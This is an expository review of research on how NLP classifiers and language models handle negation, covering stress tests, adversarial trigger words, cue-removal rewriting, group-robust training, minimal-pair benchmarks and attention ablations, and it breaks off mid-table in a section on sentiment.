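In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) began with 100 mistakes by one of the best MultiNLI models of the time and attributed 13% of them to negation words. For example, the model predicted a contradiction between a premise about dwindling enthusiasm for *The Lion King* on Broadway and a hypothesis that the show was "no longer enthusiastically attended".

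To test this on a larger scale, they appended "and false is not true" to every hypothesis in MultiNLI's development data. The clause is always true, so the new hypothesis is true exactly when the old one was, and the label stays the same. In a separate test they appended "and true is true", which has no negation word and can therefore serve as a control. Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020), in *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, ran both tests on BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, another pretrained model. These are the accuracies on the genres that also appear in the training data:

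| Model | Original | "and true is true" | "and false is not true" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stacked BiLSTM | 74.2% | 47.2% | 39.5% |
| Stacked BiLSTM with gated attention | 73.7% | 58.3% | 52.4% |
| RiverCorners | 71.3% | 53.7% | 49.5% |
| InferSent | 70.3% | 50.0% | 46.8% |
| BiLSTM | 70.2% | 57.0% | 51.4% |
| Bag of words | 63.5% | 53.6% | 43.7% |
| BERT | 86.0% | 61.2% | 57.3% |
| XLNet | 89.2% | 71.0% | 60.0% |
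| RoBERTa | 90.0% | 64.3% | 59.0% |

Adding the clause with "not" lowered the six older models' scores by 23 points on average, and adding the control clause lowered them by 17. About three quarters of the drop therefore came from adding any irrelevant clause. The remaining six points can't all be attributed to "not", because the two clauses also differ in the word "false".

The types of error are also evidence against "not" acting as a contradiction cue. If it had, the models should have labelled more entailments and neutral pairs as contradictions, but Naik and colleagues found no such increase. The extra errors were wrong "neutral" answers, which they attribute to the added words reducing the overlap between the two sentences. Aspillaga and colleagues found that 93% of BERT's errors and 91% of XLNet's were entailments labelled neutral, while 85% of RoBERTa's were neutral pairs labelled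 entailment.

Overlap may not fully explain the effect either. When Aspillaga and colleagues added "and true is true" to the hypothesis once, XLNet's accuracy fell by about 20 points, but as they repeated the clause up to five times, accuracy recovered almost completely. If accuracy had fallen because too few words matched the premise, more repetition should not have helped.

Naik and colleagues also retrained two models on data that included a copy of every example with the "not" clause added. The simple BiLSTM recovered to 68.9% on that clause but scored only 49.0% when the clause was "green is not red", which is also a true statement containing "not", so it had learned to ignore only the one phrase.

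### "Nobody" in front of the hypothesis

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, let an algorithm choose the word. It starts by putting "the" in front of every hypothesis with a given label, then looks for a replacement that pushes the model towards a chosen wrong label. Trying every word on every example would be slow, so the algorithm estimates each word's effect from the gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss changes fastest. If *e* is the current word's vector and *L* is the loss for the wrong label, the algorithm picks the word whose vector *e*′ minimizes

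(*e*′ − *e*)ᵀ ∇*L*

It then repeats the process from the new word, using a fresh batch of examples each time.

The researchers ran the search on SNLI's development data with two models from before BERT, ESIM and Decomposable Attention (DA). They tested the resulting words on the test data, with those two models and a third, DA-ELMo, which the search had not used. "Nobody" was the most effective word overall:

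| Model | Entailment, original | Entailment, with "nobody" | Neutral, original | Neutral, with "nobody" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ESIM | 89.5% | 0.03% | 84.6% | 0.5% |
| DA | 89.5% | 0.15% | 79.7% | 8.5% |
| DA-ELMo | 90.9% | 0.50% | 83.0% | 13.6% |

Adding "nobody" pushed predictions towards contradiction, unlike adding the clause with "not". DA labelled 99.4% of the entailments as contradictions when "nobody" was added to the front, which is consistent with the word's place at the top of SNLI's list of contradiction words.

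These accuracies are measured against the old labels, and it is doubtful that those still apply. Some image captions have no subject, so putting "nobody" in front of "sitting on a bench" clearly denies that anyone is sitting there. If the premise describes someone on a bench, "contradiction" is then the right answer. Adding "nobody" to a full sentence makes it ungrammatical, as in "nobody a woman makes a purchase", but a reader might still take it as a denial. The near-zero scores on entailments therefore show that "nobody" has a very large effect on these models, but not that all the new answers are wrong.

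The neutral examples are more telling, because denying a hypothesis that could be either true or false given the premise should produce another neutral hypothesis. Yet DA labelled 91.5% of the neutral examples as contradictions. That label would be defensible only if "nobody" were a separate remark that no one is there, which is an odd reading of most of these sentences.

Words that aren't negations had much the same effect. Wallace and colleagues put other words with a high PMI for contradiction in front of entailed hypotheses, and DA's accuracy fell to 2.3% with "no", 1.5% with "tv" and 3.8% with "naked". Adding "tv" to a true caption is unlikely to make it false, so the drop is hard to explain except by the word's association with the label.

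A random word can also do some damage. Verma and Agarwal (2024), in *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks*, measured how much with ELECTRA-Small. They put either a trigger word, such as "nobody" or "cats", or a randomly chosen word in front of SNLI hypotheses:

| Correct label | Original | Random word | Trigger word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entailment | 90.2% | 71.2% | 25.8% |
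| Neutral | 86.7% | 84.0% | 25.8% |
| Contradiction | 91.1% | 91.6% | 83.6% |

Random words lowered accuracy on entailments by 19 points, mostly because the model switched to "neutral". Triggers lowered it by 64 points, and the share of entailments labelled as contradictions rose from 2% to 41%, compared with 7% for random words. The triggers came from a search on ESIM, so ELECTRA-Small must have learned some of the same associations from SNLI. It was still much less affected than the older models, which got almost no entailments right.

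### Rewriting a sentence without the cue

Deletion avoids inserting a word where it doesn't belong, but it can also change the label. In a sentiment classification example from *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016), a recurrent network did better on the positive sentence "is n't it great ?" after the "n't" was erased. The negation had misled the network, but the remaining sentence, "is it great ?", is no longer clearly praise. Researchers who want to keep the label often have to rewrite more of the sentence.

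UNMASK, which Ravuru and Srivastava published in August 2026, automates this, including the choice of cues. On MultiNLI it works as follows:

1. **Propose cues.** GPT-4o reads 5,000 training pairs in batches, without their labels, and describes patterns in the wording. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code. Of 625 proposals, 172 remained after checking and the removal of near-duplicates.
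2. **Test them on held-out data.** A program looks for links between patterns and labels in 70% of the pairs, then checks whether they reappear in the other 30%. The odds ratio must be at least 1.5 in both parts. The ten best patterns go forward, ranked by odds ratio, reliability and how often they apply.
3. **Screen for reliance.** A contradiction cue passes if the classifier wrongly answers "contradiction" more often on pairs with the cue than on pairs without it. All ten passed for both BERT and RoBERTa.
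4. **Rewrite the pairs.** GPT-4o removes the cue with as small an edit as it can while keeping the label. The code from the first step confirms that the cue has gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new pair without seeing the intended label. GPT-4o gets feedback on rejected edits and tries again.
5. **Measure the shift.** For each accepted edit, the program computes

Δ*p* = *p*(label | edited pair) − *p*(label | original pair)

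where "label" is the one the cue predicts. Ravuru and Srivastava count a cue as used if the probability falls by more than three percentage points on average and a paired t-test gives *p* < 0.01.

In all three training runs, BERT used the same nine cues and RoBERTa used the same six. Three measures of word overlap that predict entailment caused the largest shifts, of 11 to 15 points. A cue based on the length of the hypothesis shifted predictions of "neutral" by 11 points. The other six cues predict contradiction, and all involve negation or words like "always". The shifts below appear to be BERT's, because RoBERTa's were under three points for the cues that only BERT used.

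| Cue | Odds ratio | Share of contradictions with the cue | Average shift | Used by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | 2.86 | 31.6% | −7.9 points | both |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one of the sentences | 5.58 | 6.4% | −8.6 | both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | 5.39 | 4.2% | −6.8 | BERT |
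| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | 3.35 | 2.0% | −6.7 | BERT |
| Words like "all" or "never" in both sentences, but a negative one in only one | 8.05 | 1.6% | −10.1 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | 10.01 | 1.0% | −7.4 | neither |

The introduction to *UNMASK* gives 2.86 as the odds ratio for "never" alone, but according to the appendix, that figure is for a list of 21 negation words, which is the first cue in the table.

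A shift of 7.9 points is modest. It would lower a model's confidence in "contradiction" from 90% to 82%, which wouldn't change its answer. A model that relied only on the listed negation words would have lost far more confidence. But the shifts varied widely between pairs. BERT's t-statistic of −5.75 on 421 pairs implies a standard deviation of roughly 28 points, so removing the cue must have made a large difference to some pairs and very little to others.

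### The cue with the highest odds ratio

The last cue in the table has the highest odds ratio, yet neither model met the standard for using it. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong association in the data does not guarantee that a model uses it. That is true in general, but this cue is a poor example. Its shift of −7.4 points is larger than the shifts for two cues that BERT was judged to use. It missed the standard because, with only 27 pairs to test, the result could have been chance (*p* = 0.11).

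Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the test had low power, and estimate that it had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the observed size. That figure fits a threshold of *p* < 0.05, but they used 0.01, for which I get a chance of only about 15%. They still take the result as consistent with the models not using the cue, but it is just as consistent with BERT using it about as much as the others.

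The odds ratio is also unreliable because it is based on so few examples. The held-out data had about 1,500 pairs, a third of them contradictions. A cue that appears in 1.0% of those contradictions and is right 83% of the time must have occurred in about six pairs, five of which were contradictions. One more pair that contained the cue but wasn't a contradiction would have roughly halved the odds ratio.

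The contrast between BERT and RoBERTa has better support, because both models received the same edited pairs. For "no" or "none" after a premise with a word like "is", RoBERTa's predictions barely shifted on 78 pairs (*p* = 0.91), while BERT's clearly did. The evidence for a contrast is weaker for the other two cues that only BERT used, where RoBERTa's *p*-values were 0.10 and 0.17. RoBERTa does respond to negation words, though, since removing them from the hypothesis lowered its probability of contradiction.

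### What else the edits changed

The code checks for an exact list of words, so a sentence can pass while still containing a negation. In Ravuru and Srivastava's example, the original hypothesis is that "neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples" in Nepal may take the pagoda form because "no one knows" how to build it. In the edited version, the temples "cannot" use the form because the style is "unknown". Neither "cannot" nor "unknown" is on the list, so the code counts the edit as a removal. If "cannot" affects BERT's predictions much as "not" does, the measured shift understates BERT's reliance on negation.

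Other features of the method could make the shift too large. When a pair contains several cues, GPT-4o tries to remove them all at once. The temple edit removed four of the six contradiction cues, and its whole effect can count towards each of those four. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore describe the shift as an upper bound on what any one cue contributes. They also note that a rewrite can't keep everything else in the sentence the same.

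They report no control edits, which would be rewrites of similar size that leave the cue in place. This matters because the original pairs came from the models' training data, and a model may be more confident about a sentence from its training data than about any new version of it. The tests with "and true is true" and with random words show how much of an apparent effect can disappear with a control.

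Some edits may also have changed the correct label. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits, half from NLI and half from toxic comment detection, and found that 94 had kept their label. For NLI, the figure was 45 out of 50. The five NLI failures were mild, such as "never" becoming "rarely", but even a small change can turn a contradiction into a neutral pair. If one edit in ten did this and the model responded perfectly, its average probability of contradiction could fall by up to ten points without any reliance on a shortcut, which is more than the 7.9 points for negation words.

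For at least one cue, RoBERTa's results make it less likely that BERT's predictions changed because the edits changed the correct label. RoBERTa is the more accurate model, so its predictions should also have changed if the edits had often changed the correct label. But on the 78 pairs with "no" or "none", only BERT's predictions changed. These pairs are therefore better evidence of a shortcut in BERT than the pairs with cues that changed both models' predictions.

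### Why deleting "excellent" changed almost nothing

Ravuru and Srivastava also applied UNMASK to film reviews, using one BERT model for SST-2 and another for IMDB, a dataset of longer reviews. The cues it found were mostly lists of sentiment words, such as "superb", "excellent" and "wonderful". Five cues on SST-2 and eight on IMDB occurred often enough to test, and by the same standard BERT used none of them. The average shift was 0.26 percentage points on SST-2 and 0.67 on IMDB.

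Ravuru and Srivastava expected this result. In their view, sentiment words predict the label because they express what the task measures, so they are not a shortcut like negation in NLI. That may well be right, but it doesn't explain why removing the words had so little effect. A classifier would use the word "excellent" whether it understood the review or merely counted words of praise. In their appendix, they go further and describe these as correlations that "models have learned to ignore".

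The test can't rule out that a model relies on expressions of praise, because the edit has to keep the review's sentiment. If the review is still positive after "excellent" is deleted, something else in it must express the praise, and a model that relies entirely on such expressions can still give the same answer.

Even plain deletion would often have little effect, because a review usually contains more than one sign of the writer's opinion. Take an invented classifier that does nothing but add up points for sentiment words and turn the total, *s*, into a probability:

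*p*(positive) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

A review with eight points gets a probability of 99.97%. Removing a word worth two points lowers it to 99.75%, a shift of about 0.2 percentage points, which is close to the average on SST-2. If that word were the only one in the review, removing it would lower the probability from 88% to 50%, even though the classifier adds two points for the word in both reviews. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) calls this problem saturation and illustrates it with a network in which either of two inputs is enough to produce the full output, so switching off one changes nothing. IMDB reviews average 231 words, which leaves room for many other signs of the writer's opinion. Measuring the change in *s* instead of the probability would avoid part of the problem.

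*Double Trouble* (2021) gives an extreme example from the same collection of reviews as SST-2. A classifier labelled "Enormously entertaining for moviegoers of any age" as positive, and still did so with a confidence of 1.0 when any single word was deleted. An unchanged prediction therefore doesn't show that the classifier ignored the deleted word, because by that reasoning it would have ignored every word in the sentence.

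Inserting words gives very different results. Wallace and colleagues excluded sentiment words from their search for triggers in film reviews because words like "amazing" would have worked too easily. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested such words in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*. Putting "bad bad bad" in front of positive reviews reduced a classifier's accuracy on them from 91% to 38%, and putting "positive positive" in front of negative reviews reduced it from 89% to 47%. The added words may have made the sentiment of some reviews more mixed, and this classifier was different from the ones Ravuru and Srivastava tested. But a classifier that had learned to ignore sentiment words would not have changed its answer on more than half of the positive reviews.

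## Test sentences in which negation does not mean contradiction

A model can mishandle negation by predicting "contradiction" whenever a negation word appears, or by ignoring the word. Inserting or deleting a word shows how much that word changes a prediction. Telling these two errors apart requires sentences for which each error gives a different prediction.

The table below compares the correct label with the answers of two imaginary models, each of which makes one of the errors and no other mistakes. The pair about the rabbis comes from *A Multilingual Benchmark for Probing Negation-Awareness with Minimal Pairs* (Hartmann, de Lhoneux and colleagues, 2021). The premise about a film called *Quay* comes from *Towards the Roots of the Negation Problem* (Vrabcová, Kadlčík and colleagues, 2025).

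| Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label | Model that treats negation as contradiction | Model that ignores negation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The rabbis were not impressed by these signs | It was certain that the rabbis saw the signs | entailment | contradiction | entailment |
| *Quay* premiered in New York City | *Quay* didn't premiere in New York | contradiction | contradiction | entailment |
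| *Quay* premiered in New York City | *Quay* didn't premiere in LA | entailment | contradiction | contradiction |

The rabbis saw the signs whether or not the signs impressed them, so a model that ignores "not" still gets that example right. Only the model that ignores negation gets the New York hypothesis wrong. Both models get the LA hypothesis wrong with the same answer, so it can't be used to distinguish them. The model that treats negation as contradiction labels it a contradiction because of the "n't", and the model that skips the "n't" does so because it reads "*Quay* premiered in LA", which is false.

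Ignoring negation, or always treating it as a sign of contradiction, barely changes a model's score on ordinary tests. In 20,000 SNLI pairs, Vrabcová and colleagues found a common negation marker in only 868 hypotheses, or 4.3%. A model that ignored negation in every hypothesis would lose at most about four points. A model that called all 868 pairs contradictions would lose less, since many of them are contradictions. *Thunder-NUBench* (2025), a benchmark for negation, repeats the common criticism that SNLI, SST-2 and similar datasets contain few negations, and that those few rarely determine the answer.

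### Splitting MultiNLI into six groups

One remedy is to score the rare cases separately. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divided MultiNLI into six groups by label and by whether the hypothesis contains a negation word ("nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing"). The worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the six groups' accuracies.

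The standard test data had too few of the rare examples to score them reliably, so the researchers pooled the public data and divided it again, with half for training and 30% for testing. Of the 206,175 training examples, only 1,521 (0.7%) were entailments with a negation word. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, which is a weighted sum over the groups:

average loss = Σ *p*ᵍ*L*ᵍ

Here *p*ᵍ is the share of examples in group *g*, and *L*ᵍ is the average loss on that group. If the loss on every entailment with a negation word rose by 1, the average loss over all examples would rise by only about 0.007.

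The alternative that they tested, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), minimizes the largest of the six group losses instead. In practice, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high losses, and uses those weights to decide how strongly each example changes the model. These are BERT's test accuracies:

| Training method | Passes through the data | Average | Worst group |
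| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 20 | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| Ordinary | 3 | 82.8% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO | 20 | 82.0% | 66.4% |
| Group DRO | 3 | 81.4% | 77.7% |

After 20 passes of ordinary training, BERT got at least 99.9% of the training examples right in every group. It had apparently memorized the exceptions, because it still got a third of new examples from the worst group wrong. Group DRO did no better after 20 passes, since by then there was hardly any training loss left to reduce in any group.

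With three passes, it raised worst-group accuracy by almost 12 points and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 points. BERT could therefore learn a better rule from the same examples, but ordinary training did little to favor that rule. Showing BERT equal numbers of examples from each group didn't help, and worst-group accuracy was 64.8%. Sagawa and colleagues think this put too much emphasis on the rare examples.

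### What the worst group shows about the cue

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) used the same six groups and found that the worst group tends to be neutral examples with a negation word, rather than the smallest group, entailments with a negation word. BERT got about 65% of the worst group right and 77% of the next worst.

If the neutral examples with a negation word are the worst group, BERT was at least 12 points better on neutral examples without one, so the low score isn't just due to neutral pairs being hard. BERT also got at least 77% of the entailments with a negation word right, whereas a model that always predicted "contradiction" for such examples would have got none right. BERT seems to have leaned towards "contradiction" when one of these words was present, without following a fixed rule. This is partly an inference,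 because worst-group accuracy doesn't show which wrong label the model chose.

Jones and colleagues also let the model decline to answer when its confidence was low, as Schwartz and Stanovsky later recommended. When BERT answered only the half of the test examples on which it was most confident, its accuracy rose from 77% to 95% on the next-worst group, but only from 65% to 75% on the worst group.

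"Not" isn't one of the four words that define the groups, so a hypothesis like "The differential will not grow" counts as having no negation. Negation in the premise doesn't count either. *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities* (2022) uses a list of 17 words for MultiNLI, including "not", "none" and "neither" but also "only", "yet", "refuse" and "fail". Worst-group accuracies based on the two lists are not directly comparable because they are measured on different sets of sentences.

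### Removing a negation and relabelling the pair

The six groups contain different sentences, which may differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to negation. Hartmann and colleagues avoided this problem with minimal pairs, in which the same example appears with and without a negation. They took sentences with exactly one negation from XNLI, a multilingual test set whose English part was collected in the same way as MultiNLI. They then removed the negation, corrected the grammar and labelled the new example by hand. In their English data, "not" was the most common negation, with 685 occurrences, compared with 127 of "no" and 126 of "never".

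Removing the negation changed the correct label in 69% of the English pairs. For example, the premise "My grandfather was not a nice man" contradicts a hypothesis that calls him the nicest guy you'll ever meet. Without the "not", the label becomes neutral, because a nice man isn't necessarily the nicest. In the other 31%, including the rabbi example, the label stayed the same. Models fail on the pairs whose label changes if they ignore negation, and on the rest if they react to the mere presence of a negation word.

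Hartmann and colleagues fine-tuned a multilingual version of BERT on English MultiNLI. They then took the examples that it had labelled correctly with the negation and checked its answers after the removal. These are the English pairs whose correct label changed:

| Correct label before and after removal | Changed to the correct label | Kept the old label | Changed to the other wrong label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
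| Entailment to contradiction | 76.7% | 12.7% | 10.7% |
| Neutral to contradiction | 72.2% | 27.8% | 0% |
| Contradiction to entailment | 70.4% | 11.1% | 18.5% |
| Contradiction to neutral | 48.4% | 32.3% | 19.4% |

BERT kept the old label in 11% to 32% of cases. It would have done so every time if it had ignored negation. The hardest change was from contradiction to neutral, as in the grandfather example. This may be partly because the two sentences still share most of their content after the edit, and earlier work had found that models associate high overlap with labels other than neutral.

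BERT changed its answers less often when removing the negation left the correct label unchanged. It still answered "contradiction" for 85% of the English contradictions that didn't depend on the negation. The figure was between 67% and 80% in Bulgarian, German, French and Chinese, where it had seen no NLI training examples. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that the model may rely on superficial cues even more in those languages than in English.

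### A negation in only one of the two sentences

When the researchers removed a negation from English neutral pairs that should have stayed neutral, BERT switched to "contradiction" in 18% of cases. If the presence of a negation word were the only cue for contradiction, removing one should not have had this effect.

Hartmann and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the sentences. In about 29% of the edited examples across the five languages, both sentences had contained a negation, so removing one left only one sentence negated. BERT had apparently learned to associate that pattern with contradiction, a cue that hypothesis-only classifiers can't detect.

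When the edited examples that still contained a negation were left out, BERT's accuracy on English pairs that changed from entailment to contradiction fell from 76.7% to 65.0%. On pairs that changed from neutral to contradiction, it fell from 72.2% to 42.9%, but the 42.9% could come from as few as seven pairs. Accuracy on pairs that changed from contradiction to neutral rose from 48.4% to 54.5%. All three changes are in the direction expected if the mismatch pushed BERT towards "contradiction".

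The strongest evidence for the first error comes from pairs made in the other direction. In 2020 Hossain and others had inserted "not" into MultiNLI pairs and relabelled them. Hartmann and colleagues removed the original versions from the training data and tested BERT on both versions:

- When the "not" turned an entailment into a contradiction, BERT changed its answer correctly in 84.7% of cases.
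- When the "not" turned a contradiction into an entailment, BERT did so in only 33.9%. It kept answering "contradiction" in 35.7% and chose "neutral" in the rest.

BERT was usually right when a sentence with "not" was a contradiction, and much less accurate when it wasn't. A model that treated "not" as a cue for contradiction would show this pattern, while a model that ignored the word would have done badly on both kinds of sentence. Some of the difference may have another cause, because it could be harder to infer that the denial of a false statement is true.

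### Negated hypotheses in four languages

The same questions apply to prompted language models, although no one has fine-tuned them on a particular dataset's labels. Vrabcová and colleagues built two test sets for them, NoSNLI-ML from SNLI and NoFEVER-ML from a fact-checking dataset based on Wikipedia. They removed the neutral pairs because negating a neutral hypothesis has no consistent effect on its label. They then used a program to negate the main verb of each remaining hypothesis, or remove any existing negation, and checked and corrected all the English results.

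The English sets contain 2,600 items from FEVER and 6,261 from SNLI, each with a premise and two opposite hypotheses. DeepL, a translation program, produced versions in Czech, German and Ukrainian, and the researchers checked 600 rows of each translated set. They then asked nine instruction-tuned models with open weights to answer "True" or "False" for each hypothesis, given the premise. The table gives the relative fall in accuracy from hypotheses without negation to hypotheses with it, averaged over the languages:

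| Model | Parameters | Fall on FEVER | Fall on SNLI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 | 3 billion | 12.6% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 8.8% | 11.0% |
| Llama 3 | 70 billion | 1.7% | 8.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 billion | 28.0% | 35.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 7.4% | 15.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 72 billion | 4.1% | 15.1% |
| Mistral | 12 billion | 9.4% | 11.8% |
| Mistral | 22 billion | 4.4% | 18.8% |
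| Mistral | 123 billion | 1.9% | 10.4% |

Earlier studies were less encouraging about the effect of model size. *Language models are not naysayers* (2023) reported that larger models were less sensitive to negation than smaller ones. Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues, in *Beyond Positive Scaling*, found that accuracy on negated questions could fall as models grew, fall and then rise, or rise throughout. The trend shifted from falling towards rising with better prompts or stronger model families.

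Vrabcová and colleagues conclude that larger models handle negation better. The evidence is good on FEVER, where the rank correlation between size and robustness is about 0.9 in every language. On SNLI the correlations are between 0.15 and 0.40, which could easily be chance with only nine models. Apart from the smallest Qwen model, the SNLI results show no clear benefit from size. The researchers think the two datasets differ because FEVER's premises are longer and state the relevant facts explicitly, while SNLI relies more on common sense.

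SNLI's convention that both sentences describe the same scene may also be responsible. Under it, a report of a boat sinking in the Pacific entails "A boat did not sink in the Atlantic". The convention isn't in the prompt, so a careful reader might answer "False" to both that hypothesis and "A boat sank in the Atlantic", because the premise supports neither. The test would count "False" on the negated hypothesis as a failure to handle negation.

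The preprint *Negation* (2025) also raises the possibility that Qwen's training data included SNLI's test items, because the Qwen models did unusually well on English SNLI hypotheses without negation, but not on the negated or translated ones. Such a leak would exaggerate the fall in accuracy on negated hypotheses. It probably isn't the main reason for the Qwen models' results, though, because their accuracy on SNLI fell about as much in Czech and German as in English.

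The choice of dataset mattered more than the language. For the three largest models, the average fall in each of the four languages was between 1.8% and 2.9% on FEVER and between 10.1% and 13.6% on SNLI. Czech had the largest fall on SNLI. The paper is inconsistent about whether the languages differ reliably. Its summary of the results describes the variation as statistically insignificant, but its test gives *p* = 0.0046.

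### Which error the prompted models made

A fall in accuracy on negated hypotheses doesn't show which of the two errors caused it. Vrabcová and colleagues also report how often a model gave opposite answers to the two hypotheses in an item, as it always should. In the English FEVER set, the hypothesis without negation is true in 1,513 of the 2,600 items. That makes it possible to work out what each imaginary model from the start of the section would score:

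| Model | Accuracy on negated hypotheses | Opposite answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reads perfectly | 100% | 100% |
| Answers "False" to every negated hypothesis | 58% | 58% |
| Ignores negation | 0% | 0% |

Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters gave opposite answers to 94.8% of the English FEVER items, close to what a perfect reader would score. The smallest Qwen model did so for 64.8%. It therefore does not always ignore negation, but it may have a strong tendency to answer "False" to negated hypotheses, or it may make a mixture of errors.

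Splitting the matching answers into pairs of "True" and pairs of "False" would help separate these explanations. A model that answers "True" to both hypotheses has missed the negation, or at least hasn't treated it as a sign of falsehood. Two "False" answers could come from either error. The paper doesn't report the split, but the data and code are public.

### Why a language model might answer "frog"

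The second error is easier to see when a language model completes a sentence. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports completions such as "An animal that cannot fly is a bird". The models have open weights, about seven billion parameters each and no instruction tuning. They are not classifiers fine-tuned on labelled examples, so the results don't explain BERT's errors on MultiNLI or ARCT.

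Each test item has two prompts and two candidate answers. "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" should lead to "frog", and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" should lead to "dog". The researchers wrote 162 such questions, partly with the help of GPT-4, and put each into four sentence patterns, for 648 items. They counted an answer as correct if the model gave the right candidate the higher score, so guessing would be right half the time.

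Zhou and colleagues also measured each model's sensitivity, the share of items in which "not" moved the scores in the right direction, even if the wrong candidate stayed ahead. Suppose a model scores "frog" six points above "dog" after "indeed" but only one point above it after "not" (these figures are invented). Because the scores are logarithmic, "frog" goes from about 400 times as likely as "dog" to about three times as likely. This large shift counts toward the model's sensitivity, although its answer is still wrong.

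| Model | Accuracy without negation | Accuracy with negation | Sensitivity | Accuracy with negation, late attention blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

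On negated prompts the models did little better than guessing, and Mistral did worse. Yet the scores shifted in the right direction in over 95% of items, compared with the 50% expected if "not" had no consistent effect. This measure, sensitivity, is lenient because even the smallest shift counts. It also compares "not" with "indeed", so part of the shift may come from "indeed" making "frog" more likely. Averaging over several possible answers for each prompt raised accuracy with negation to between 53% and 64%, still far below accuracy without it.

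### Blocking the late attention layers

To find out what kept "frog" ahead, Zhou and colleagues disabled parts of the models. These language models process text in a series of layers, and in each layer a mechanism called attention brings information from earlier words to the current position. From a chosen layer through the last, the researchers restricted attention so that each position received information only from itself and the first position in the text, which holds a marker with no useful content. The later layers could still process the information already at the final position, but they could no longer bring in more from words like "amphibian".

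This raised accuracy on negated prompts to between 64% and 69%, while accuracy on the other prompts stayed close to normal. The best starting layer was past the middle in every model, such as layer 17 of 32 in Llama. The researchers tried every layer and reported the best result on the same prompts, so the gains are probably somewhat overstated. But four of the six models gained about 15 points or more, which luck is unlikely to explain.

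Zhou and colleagues conclude that the late attention layers contain a shortcut that promotes words associated with "amphibian", even when "not" comes before it. This shortcut works against an ability the model already has. OLMo-2's training history fits this account. Its accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply early in pretraining and then partly recovered, which suggests that the model was systematically drawn to the wrong answer rather than guessing.

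Blocking late attention could have improved accuracy just by making the answer "frog" less likely, so the researchers also looked for evidence of an ability to process negation. In Llama, blocking attention only around layer 14 sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts, so those layers seem to help process negation. The researchers then translated the output of the middle attention layers into the words it made more likely. These included "solid" for "not gas" and "America" for "not in Asia". Another language model found at least one word related to the negated phrase in over 80% of the examples, though it could choose from the top ten words in each of nine layers.

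The ability is still incomplete. Even with late attention blocked, the models ranked the wrong candidate higher for about a third of negated prompts, so the shortcut explains only part of their errors.

Other open models have done better on a task closer to MultiNLI. In *NegNLI-BR*, Westhelle and Moreira (2026) tested recent models on Portuguese inference pairs, some with negations that change the label and some with negations that don't. Many of the models, including small ones, handled negation effectively. The task may explain much of the contrast with Zhou and colleagues' results, because an NLI premise supplies the relevant facts, whereas "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" leaves the model to find an answer among its own associations. Further training may also matter, since Westhelle and Moreira found that models trained further after pretraining generally had internal representations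 more sensitive to negation than those of their base versions.

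## Sentiment: words that carry the meaning and words that only accompany it

In natural language inference, the label depends on both the premise and the hypothesis, so no word in the hypothesis can determine it alone. A sentiment label describes the opinion expressed in a single text, such as a film review. If a reviewer calls a film awful, that word helps make the review negative, and a classifier that responds to it is doing part of the task.

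Other words predict the label without expressing an opinion. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, fitted a simple classifier to 10,662 sentences from film reviews and looked at the words with the most weight. "Enjoyable" and "masterpiece" counted towards a positive label, but so did "spielberg". The words that counted towards a negative label included "boring", "failure" and "seagal" (the surname of an actor known mostly for martial-arts films), with "seagal" having more weight than "failure".

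Wang and Culotta call a word's link to a label genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect the word to help determine the label, and spurious otherwise. Two people sorted strongly predictive words by this definition and agreed on about 96% of them. The links were spurious for 90 of the 264 words from film reviews and 119 of the 219 words from Amazon Kindle store reviews.

### Where "not" fits

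"Not" belongs to neither group. Like an actor's name, it expresses no opinion by itself, but it can reverse an opinion that other words express. Consider again an invented classifier that adds up word scores, this time with a score for "not", and answers "positive" if the total is above zero. "Good" scores 2 and "bad" scores −2. These are the totals for three possible scores of "not":

| Phrase | Correct label | "Not" scores 0 | "Not" scores −3 | "Not" scores 3 |
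| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| good | positive | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| bad | negative | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| not good | negative | 2 (wrong) | −1 | 5 (wrong) |
| not bad | positive | −2 (wrong) | −5 (wrong) | 1 |

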